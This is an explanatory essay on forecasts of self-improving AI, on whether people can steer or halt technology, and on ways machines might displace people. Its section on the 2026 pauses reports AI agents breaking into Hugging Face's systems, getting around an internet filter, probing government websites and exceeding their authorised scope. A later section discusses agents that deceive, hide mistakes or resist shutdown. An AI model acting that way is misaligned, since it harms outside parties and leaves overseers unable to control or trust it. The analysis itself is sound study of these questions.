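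Better algorithms may also be useless without bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once efficiency has caught up with compute, further algorithmic discoveries don't help without more chips. Real algorithms probably depend less on compute than this, but studies of recent progress have found larger gains at large scales than at small ones.

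More chips need more power. Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature run down for lack of resources such as energy, but he thinks foreseeable supplies would last for many generations of machines. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall from energy or chip shortages unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. But as with Modis's S-curves, the lack of flattening so far gives little indication of where the limit is.

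The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main limit lies outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, which happens only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

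Slow adoption wouldn't stop a laboratory from using its own models as soon as they were ready. But laboratories need money for chips, and in the long run most of it has to come from customers. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues on similar grounds that faster model development doesn't remove the bottlenecks in deployment. For now, investors cover much of the cost in the hope of future revenue, and while they do, the loop can improve models faster than the economy adopts them.

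### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder (May 2026) | AI that could build its own successor unaided | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's experts (August 2025) | A threefold rise in the growth rate of effective compute | 20% by 2029 |
| METR's superforecasters (August 2025) | The same | 8% by 2029 |
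| Metaculus users (July 2026) | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users (July 2026) | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (2026) | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction. Cunningham and colleagues report the first three forecasts. The stricter question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), in which superforecasters gave 2047.

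Even the same people give very different forecasts when the question changes. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For machines being able to do every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

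The rest of the disagreement is largely about the loop. Clark's forecast will hold only if, within about two years, machines overcome the weaknesses in taste and execution that Trehan and Chopra found. A mid-century date is more plausible if experiments, chips and hard-to-check work continue to limit the pace of progress. Past forecasts have missed in both directions. The machine Good forecast did not arrive by 2000, while the Forecasting Research Institute says that, judging by recent test results, its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress.

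## Can people steer or stop technological development?

Those forecasts all assume that companies will keep trying to build more capable machines. Chalmers listed deliberate prevention as one of the things that could stop an intelligence explosion, but several writers have argued that nobody could carry it out. They need to show that people can't refuse a technology even if they see it coming and want to.

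### The one best means

Ellul argued that an engineer who measures several ways of doing a job and finds one more efficient than the rest does not choose that method. The comparison settles the matter, just as four is greater than three whatever anyone thinks. He called this the automatism of technical choice, and thought a machine could make the comparison just as well. According to the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, he thought the place of technique in society changed dramatically in the eighteenth century, when people began to look for the "one best means" in every human activity.

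But a method is only efficient for some purpose. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, so anyone who cared only about speed would have called it the best airliner. Most airlines cared more about cost per passenger and didn't buy it. People have to decide what to measure before they can tell which method is most efficient. Ellul could reply that an airline with the wrong priorities goes bankrupt. That is a good reply, but it relies on competition as well as efficiency.

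Ellul also argued that technique as a whole had outgrown human control, even if people could govern individual technologies. When he put this to a conference in 1962, Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, complained that "he makes technology a Frankenstein's monster", according to *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought Ellul's idea of technique was too broad. The breadth makes the claim hard to test, because Ellul could dismiss any successful ban as control over one technology rather than the whole.

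Langdon Winner, whose snowmobile example Kelly borrowed, tried to explain the loss of control without treating technology as a monster. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he traces his interest in the subject to a 1964 speech at Berkeley, in which a student protester told the crowd to put their bodies on the gears of the machine. Winner asks "What governs?" rather than political theorists' usual question of who governs. *Reframing Technocracy*, from The Frailest Thing, quotes his discussion of this at length. He wanted to know whether an advanced society has requirements that its leaders must meet regardless of their character. A country that wants cars, for example, also needs roads, fuel, mechanics and traffic laws, whichever party is in office.

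Winner also describes "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as people adjusting their goals to suit the means they have. A school might introduce tests to find out what its pupils know, and end up teaching only what the tests can measure. Large organisations do something similar when they look for a new mission to keep their staff and equipment busy.

Winner's account is more convincing than Ellul's because people carry out every step of the process it describes. It also leaves room for them to act. Winner complains that studies of technology typically end by saying, unhelpfully, that it is "up to mankind to decide". He suggests that people deliberately disconnect parts of a system for a while to learn which they need and which they have merely got used to.

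### A path with no exits

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued in *Do Machines Make History?* that technology has to develop in a fixed order, at least in societies that want to develop machines for production. In his view, a society cannot reach the steam mill without first having the hand mill, or nuclear power without first having electricity.

Besides pointing to simultaneous invention, he noted that technology rarely makes sudden leaps. Nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700, for example. He also thought many scientists could predict in general terms what technology would be able to do 25 or 50 years ahead. He explained the order in which technologies appear by two constraints, what people know and what they can make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton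 still struggled to make a piston fit one. A network of industries had to develop before the engine was practical.

Heilbroner admitted that none of this was proof. Even if technologies had to develop in a fixed order, that wouldn't show that people have to keep developing them. His own example of interchangeable parts shows how much development depends on what a society wants. Manufacturers tried them in France and then independently in England, but the idea failed in both countries for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

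Robert Heilbroner concluded that technology seems to be beyond human control mainly in one historical period, when markets make the spread of new machines almost automatic but "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". If he was right, people lack control because they haven't built the institutions for it, and they still could.

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture, doesn't depend on the order in which people obtain the capabilities. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. The way you pour decides where the sand piles up first, but the box fills if you keep pouring.

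The conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't specify a timescale. It also covers only capabilities, not their use, so it would hold even if governments knew how to make a terrible weapon and never made it. And it is hard to disprove, because a capability that people still lack after a thousand years could be developed later.

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the company Mechanize to automate all work, go much further in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. One of their examples is the modern method of smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France both discovered in 1886. Another is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train such a model became available around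 2020.

They argue that the obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning, are weak tests. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and cloning would take decades, or even centuries, to give anyone a serious advantage. They argue that the real test is a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no substitute. They expect attempts to prevent such a technology to fail, and they think AI that fully replaces workers would be one. Unlike a vacuum cleaner, which still needs a person in the room, a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

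This claim is much narrower than the paper's title suggests, and its main example fits it only in part. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many countries that could build a bomb rely on American protection instead. That protection is a kind of substitute, but diplomats had to create it.

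Their other examples are Catholic monarchies' attempts to censor the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and America's restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. In each case the technology already existed, and a few governments tried to keep it from spreading to people who wanted it. Those failures are evidence that a technology spreads despite a ban that many haven't joined, but weaker evidence about a ban that includes everyone able to build it in the first place.

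The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but a company that hopes to speed up automation has an obvious interest in calling it inevitable. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism*, a guest essay for the Cosmos Institute, that people have steered technology before and may be able to do it again. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raises a more basic objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He accepts that humanity is not very good at acting together, but he thinks it is getting better, and that a civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose which of the possible technologies to develop. That would answer the essay's argument in principle, but it's less clear that such a civilisation will exist in time to make decisions about AI.

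### How competition takes the choice away

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explains how a society could lose control of technology even if technology has no will of its own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he agreed with a historian's older saying that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force us to do anything, but he added that "military–economic competition" forces us through it.

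The argument in *Erewhon* that people fall behind without the best machines can also apply to whole societies. When one group gains wealth or military strength from a new technology, its neighbours eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over a long enough period, only the ways of life that compete well survive, even if most people preferred something else.

The threat of losing a war can constrain governments' choices about technology even if nobody loses one. Governments imagine a defeat and try to avoid it, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid a crash. The pressure is therefore easy to miss in a close study of any single decision. Dafoe found that scholars who study daily events tend to stress people's choices, while those who study centuries tend to stress constraints.

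One of Dafoe's examples is British electricity. Britain had a patchwork of small local power companies, which the historian Thomas Hughes linked to the country's taste for local government. This lasted until it became too costly in wartime. The war must have been the First World War, not the Second as Dafoe says in the interview, because in 1926 Parliament created the board that built the national grid.

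Competition takes the choice away only under certain conditions:

- **Rivals can reach one another.** A country across an ocean from its enemies can afford to fall further behind than one with an open border.
- **The advantage is large and comes soon.** A small advantage takes generations to matter.
- **There is no adequate substitute.** A country with plenty of coal can do without reactors.
- **Rivals can't rely on each other to hold back.** If they all decline the technology, none of them gains by it.

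The larger the advantage a technology gives, the less time a country that declines it has to reconsider. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size that grow by 2% a year, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth to 3%. Its economy will take about 70 years, roughly a lifetime, to become twice as large as the other. If the technology raises growth to 12%, this will take between seven and eight years, which is time for only a couple of elections.

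### The bicycle and the power grid

Much about a technology depends on who uses it and what they want, not just on competition. In an influential 1984 paper, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle to show this. The rider of the fashionable 1870s bicycle sat above a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it partly because it was dangerous and let them show off. Many women and older men found it unsafe, and it was nearly impossible to ride in a long skirt. Pinch and Bijker argued that these groups were in effect looking at two different machines, one that worked well and one that worked badly.

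On their account, makers and riders took about 19 years, from 1879 to 1898, to settle on the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle, rather than simply discovering that it was the better design. The air tyre helped them agree. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, which didn't interest racing cyclists, and many people thought it looked ridiculous. Then riders began winning races on it, and sportsmen who had no use for a more comfortable tyre wanted it for its speed.

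Pinch and Bijker intended this as evidence against technological determinism, and it does show that people did not at first agree on what "better" meant. But the ending looks a lot like Dafoe's mechanism. Once the groups had decided what the contest was about and some racers had air tyres, the others had to get them or lose.

The historian Leo Marx also objected to treating technology as the agent. Schneider, in *Shells and peripherals*, quotes him as saying that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Marx thought that people who speak as if technology acts on its own are excusing themselves from difficult decisions. He was right about the language, but Dafoe can accept that only people make things happen, because he asks why people so often end up doing what none of them wanted.

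Thomas Hughes took a position between the two camps. He studied large systems rather than single devices. An interviewee in American Heritage points out that Edison invented a whole system for providing lighting, not just a light bulb. A young system is easy to redirect, but it becomes harder to redirect as it acquires factories, trained staff, investors and customers that depend on it. Hughes called this technological momentum.

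Thomas Hughes's best example of technological momentum is the German chemical company BASF. During the First World War it built enormous plants that used hydrogen at high pressure to make ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives. After the war, BASF still had the engineers and equipment, and it applied the same skills to making methanol and then petrol from coal. Cheap oil made the petrol unprofitable, and in 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had by then joined, persuaded the Nazi government to guarantee a price for it. Nobody had planned this outcome in 1914, but each decision made the next one easier.

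Hughes didn't think momentum was irresistible. American car makers switched to smaller, cleaner cars after 1970, and he put this down to pressure on many parts of the system at once. Dafoe thinks claims that a different start would have led to a different technology are often exaggerated, because some options, such as petrol cars in the 1920s, were more practical than others. If so, people have less freedom when a system is young than Hughes believed, though still more than they will have later.

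### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons. Nearly every country has joined. The United States and Britain, at least, seem to have refused a technology with military uses.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said that tens of thousands of people had worked on weapons that included smallpox and plague. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors,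 so the other members had no reliable way to detect the programme.

According to Alibek, Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were secretly continuing their biological weapons programme. The American promise to stop was honest, but nobody could check it. The US government still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive biological weapons programmes.

The treaty failed to stop development, but Dafoe's mechanism didn't work in the usual way either. One superpower adopted the technology, while the other, the United States, declined it for decades and lost nothing obvious. Germs are slow, unreliable and dangerous to the army that uses them, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it gave up little by holding back. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought a weapon would decide the next war.

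### Gene-edited children

Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg so that the resulting child can pass the change on. Chinese researchers reported the first edits to human embryos in 2015. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, partly because doctors already had safer ways to protect the children. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

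A third child was born from He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiments in 2019, and by the end of 2025 nobody had confirmed another case. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. None expressly allowed it, even though there was no worldwide treaty on the subject.

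People have also given up very little so far by not editing embryos. Most couples who risk passing on a serious inherited disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Any wider advantage from editing would take a generation to appear, as with cloning. The delay has lasted only about a decade and may end soon. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe, while several scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium.

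### Japan's guns

The best-known case of a country giving up a useful weapon is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. Japanese smiths learned to copy Portuguese guns in the 1540s, and within decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In the version that Noel Perrin made famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the rulers then turned from firearms back to the sword. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the shogunate brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology.

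Historians have for decades disputed the claim that Japan gave up guns in the Tokugawa period. Gunsmiths in Kunitomo and Sakai went on making matchlocks throughout the period, and regional lords kept arsenals. David Howell has shown that villagers owned a great many guns, which they used to keep boar and deer off their crops. The authorities registered these guns and restricted their use, but didn't abolish them.

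Japan did stop improving its guns for about two centuries. After the government crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, it had no major wars to fight. European armies moved from matchlocks to flintlocks and then to rifles because they kept fighting one another, but Japanese lords had no such reason to pay for better weapons. Some lords noticed that their weapons had fallen behind before any foreign fleet forced them to. The gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan demonstrated Western methods near Edo, now Tokyo, in 1841, after Britain had begun to defeat China in the First Opium War.

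Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships in 1853. According to Dafoe, he gave the Japanese white flags so that they could ask him to stop shelling them. When they asked whether he would bring his ships back the next year, he said he would bring more. Japan had to sign treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts, and the last of these terms remained until 1911. Before Perry arrived, though, its people had enjoyed two centuries with very little war.

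The corrected story is weaker evidence for deliberate restraint but stronger evidence for Dafoe's mechanism. Japan neglected military technology while it had no serious rival within reach, and within about 15 years of Perry's arrival it had a new government determined to modernise. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that Japan could wait as long as it did largely because the sea protected it. A country on the plains of central Asia could not have waited so long.

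### Delaying a technology, or changing what comes first

Even Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, though they treat this as a minor concession. A delay can matter a lot. If a government postpones a dangerous machine by 60 years, most adults alive today will never have to live with it. A much shorter delay can be worthwhile if people use the time to prepare. In July 1974 leading biologists, who did not want to give up recombinant DNA technology, asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments until they knew how to contain it. Biologists met at Asilomar in California the following February, agreed on precautions and went back to work.

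Delay can also do harm. Barnett and colleagues argue that automation will bring medical cures that greatly extend people's lives. If they are right, some people would die waiting for those cures during a delay. That is a reason to weigh a delay carefully, though it doesn't show that one is impossible.

People can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. Dafoe's example is the seat belt. It doesn't require an engine, so someone could have perfected it before the car, and drivers wouldn't have had to wait decades for it. Similarly, researchers can prepare a vaccine before an epidemic, or engineers can make a clean source of power cheap enough to replace a dirty one.

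Speeding up the development of a preferred technology has worked at least once. From 2000 onwards, German subsidies created a market for solar panels that were far too expensive to compete on their own. Chinese factories expanded to supply it, and the price fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s. Cheap solar power had always been physically possible, but political decisions made it arrive sooner. Drago wants an equivalent for AI, a technology that would be just as powerful but keep people in charge.

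Dafoe supports such work and thinks the whole field of AI safety depends on it, but he doubts that it is easy. Someone has to find two practical technical paths while businesses are searching hard for even one, and then foresee where each will lead. He also thinks breakthroughs tend to come when conditions are ready for them. The mathematical methods behind neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful, and after that someone was bound to try them. This suggests that restricting the supply of chips would slow AI more effectively than discouraging particular ideas.

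### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies held back their own products, which makes the year a small test of these arguments. In February, though, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). This is almost exactly what Dafoe's mechanism predicts. Anthropic changed its promise to avoid losing its market to a less careful rival, before any such loss had occurred.

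Then in July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes the attack. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work. The table's details of the August pauses come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The September entries come from Press Trust of India and Reuters reports.

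| Company and date of the news | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | All other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it has more safeguards |
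| OpenAI, 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Beyond the planned date in October |

The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) attributes OpenAI's September pause in training to an agent that got around an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

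No law required the companies to do any of this, and they did it while competing intensely. OpenAI's decision to stop is evidence that competition leaves companies some choice. Self-interest was probably part of the reason. A model that breaks into other people's computers exposes its maker to lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so holding it back may have been good for business. Competition also favours agents that follow instructions, because they are more useful to customers.

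The pauses were also short or partial, and other work continued. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it resumed its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. On 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026). A company can evidently stop for a few weeks and remain competitive, but nobody has tested whether it could do so after stopping for two years while its rivals carried on.

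Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed more lasting measures in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, companies to coordinate the pace of progress and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), Altman agreed that AI development needs to be paced and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. But evaluators don't slow development by themselves, and a company can admit them without falling behind its competitors. The steps that would set a pace need everyone's agreement, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

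A government could solve this problem by binding all the companies at once. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). President Trump refused to slow the industry, saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, September 2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

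The US government has the legal power to license large training runs and inspect the companies that carry them out, but it has decided not to use that power, so this refusal isn't evidence that nobody can control AI. Governments do restrict AI when they want to. In July, Chinese rules on humanlike AI services came into force, and ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some of their custom agents, according to the *South China Morning Post*. But these rules govern a product inside one country, and they don't require China to give up anything that a rival might use against it.

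Meanwhile, momentum in Hughes's sense is making a slowdown more expensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of this money goes into data centres, and their owners will want to keep them busy, as BASF did with its hydrogen plants.

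Competition between countries is harder to suspend than competition between companies, because no government has authority over them. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The agreement doesn't limit what either country may build. If they ever want to agree on limits, they will need a way to check each other's compliance, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. Large data centres are at least easier to find than a secret laboratory, since the biggest use as much electricity as a city.

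## How might machines replace people?

Machines could surpass people at nearly everything without replacing them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet people still play chess, and the best professionals earn a living from it because fans want to watch people play. Anyone who predicts replacement therefore has to assume something besides capable machines, and the four main accounts differ in what they assume.

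| Route | What it needs besides capable machines |
|---|---|
| Economic displacement | Machines work for less than it costs to keep a person alive, and people have no other income |
| Selection | The machines that spread most are harmful to people, and nobody weeds them out |
| Gradual disempowerment | Economies, cultures and governments serve people mainly because they need them |
| Merger | People join with machines, and the result no longer counts as human |

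### Too expensive to employ

Moravec expected machines to replace people and was content with the prospect. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a future in which the human race has been "swept away by the tide of cultural change". *Robot* (1999) explains how this could happen in a completely free market. Robot companies competing for materials, energy and space would bid up prices until people couldn't afford to live.

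Moravec compared machines replacing people with what happened when a land bridge joined North and South America and northern mammals displaced most of the southern marsupials. The comparison overstates the northern mammals' role, because the large marsupial predators seem to have died out before most of their northern rivals arrived, and an opossum of southern origin now lives as far north as Canada. Moravec also thought governments could tax the robot companies and support everyone in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

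Some economists answer the fear that machines will replace people with the principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can translate 1,000 pages or pack 200 boxes in a day, while a person can translate 10 pages or pack 20 boxes. The machine is 100 times faster at translating but only 10 times faster at packing, so the person should pack boxes and buy the translations she needs.

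Her pay depends on what it costs to hire a machine. She packs a tenth as many boxes as the machine, so nobody will pay her more than a tenth of that cost. The table assumes that competition sets the prices and that machines do both kinds of work.

| | Machines are scarce | Machines are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Hire of a machine for a day | $1,000 | $50 |
| Price of a translated page | $1 | $0.05 |
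| Price of packing a box | $5 | $0.25 |
| Most a person can earn in a day | $100 | $5 |

In both cases, a day of packing earns her enough to buy 100 translated pages, ten times as many as she could translate herself, so she always gains from trade. But if food and housing cost $20 a day, she can't live on her wage once renting a machine costs less than $200 a day.

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith responds to the fear that people will become "obsolete like horses". He expects them to keep well-paid jobs even if machines become better at every one. His argument relies on computing power staying too scarce to waste on work people can do. But manufacturers have every reason to build more machines while each one earns far more than it costs. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* notes that the world already makes about 90 million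 cars a year, and thinks a similar output of humanoid robots would be a shock to demand for human labour. The commenter argues that if robots could do any job for about a twentieth of what a person costs, companies that didn't use them would go out of business, and robots would end up with all the jobs.

Two centuries of automation have raised wages, but Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that a machine able to replace workers in every task might break that pattern. The best reason to doubt this is that machines would also make most things cheaper. If living costs fell as far as wages, workers would be no worse off. In some economic models, average wages stay above their old level even as workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero, because people could keep producing for one another as before. But they would need land and energy to do so, and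 the owners of machines might outbid them for both. Moravec's argument therefore depends more on competition for scarce resources than on how well machines work.

Britain's working horses show how machines can replace workers. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports that their number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after steam engines had taken over long-distance transport. Railways had given horses more work, because horses carried goods to and from the stations. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to fewer than two million by 1924, because the wage at which all the horses could have kept working was too low to pay for their feed.

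The comparison between workers and horses holds for the labour market but not for what happens afterwards. Horses owned nothing, and their owners decided whether to breed or slaughter them, whereas people can own the machines that replace them and vote to tax the machines' owners. Many people also prefer a human nurse, priest or footballer, but that preference might not preserve enough jobs. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

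### Who is breeding the machines?

Hendrycks expects companies and armies to copy whichever AI agents get the best results, and his argument would apply even if people could still find work. If one agent has orders never to break the law and another has orders not to get caught breaking it, the second has more options. It should eventually earn more for its owner, and rival companies will then copy it. Agents that deceive people or make themselves hard to switch off could spread in the same way. Hendrycks adds that many generations of AI could pass in minutes, so selection might change machines far faster than it changes animals.

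Hendrycks calls an AI agent selfish if it acts in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense. By this definition, an AI that takes someone's job is often selfish even if it has no intentions. A tractor that displaced farm workers would be selfish too, yet nobody expects tractors to resist their owners. Selection may well favour machines that are selfish in this broad sense, but Hendrycks needs a much narrower definition to show that they would seek power.

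In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but note that dogs do too. Breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by deciding which ones reproduce. Companies similarly decide which AI systems to develop and release, so GPT-5 didn't arise from GPT-4 beating other programs in the wild. Domesticated animals aren't always safe, because their traits depend on what breeders want, and people have also bred dogs to fight.

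No company competing for customers chooses the overall result, as a single breeder would. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became safer in a competitive market. Passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it, and an airline that neglected it could go bankrupt. Pan Am went bankrupt after the Lockerbie bombing exposed its poor security and led to expensive settlements.

Competition gives airlines a strong reason to prevent crashes because their customers are on board, but it gives much less protection to people who aren't customers. Cars, for example, have become far safer for the people inside them, but many buyers have chosen taller vehicles. In 2023 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that vehicles with high bonnets were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than those with low, sloping ones. AI could develop in a similar way.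 Someone who hires an agent to negotiate a contract wants it to be honest with him, but he may profit if it deceives the other side. Competition should therefore favour agents that are loyal to whoever pays for them, even when this harms others, unless the law makes such harm expensive.

Breeders can also select only for traits they notice. Hendrycks points out that a product may spread because it is useful or merely because it appears useful. Boudry and Friederich answer that a machine would already have to be selfish before it would hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good answer for a machine that schemes to survive, but some deception doesn't require that motive. If users rate a model that hides its mistakes higher than one that admits them, training on those ratings will favour hiding mistakes.

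Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision. They think, though, that a superintelligent machine would probably plan its own development rather than leave it to blind selection. That may be right, but people would be no safer if the machine planned for goals they didn't share.

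In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry contrasts the evolutionary argument with the better-known claim that an intelligent machine will protect itself because it can't achieve any goal once switched off. He considers natural selection a proven source of selfishness, but thinks the other claim makes contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) extends the reply to Hendrycks, arguing that AI will tend to be submissive because people select it for usefulness. The danger is then that it flatters people who have unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions and makes them more extreme, which would harm its users but not replace them.

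### Institutions that no longer need people

In April 2000 *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. A passage quoted in a book by Kurzweil had disturbed him. It turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who argued that people might drift into depending on machines so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. Joy condemned the bombings but thought the argument deserved an answer. He worried most that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves out of control, and he proposed giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. No government has given up research into robotics or AI.

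*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the argument about dependence in much more detail, claiming that people could lose control of society without any machine trying to seize it. It holds that our institutions serve us reasonably well because we influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without our work. If machines do the work, institutions will no longer need ours, and our deliberate influence may weaken too.

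People buy most of what other people produce. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to labour. A café serves people because they have money, and most of them have it because they work. If AI did their jobs, that money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

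Culture has depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined everyone who believed in it would usually disappear with their community, which set a rough limit on how harmful ideas could become. If AI systems wrote, selected and repeated most of what people read, an idea could spread even if it ruined its human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, the conversations ended up in training data, and later models from other companies could easily imitate it.

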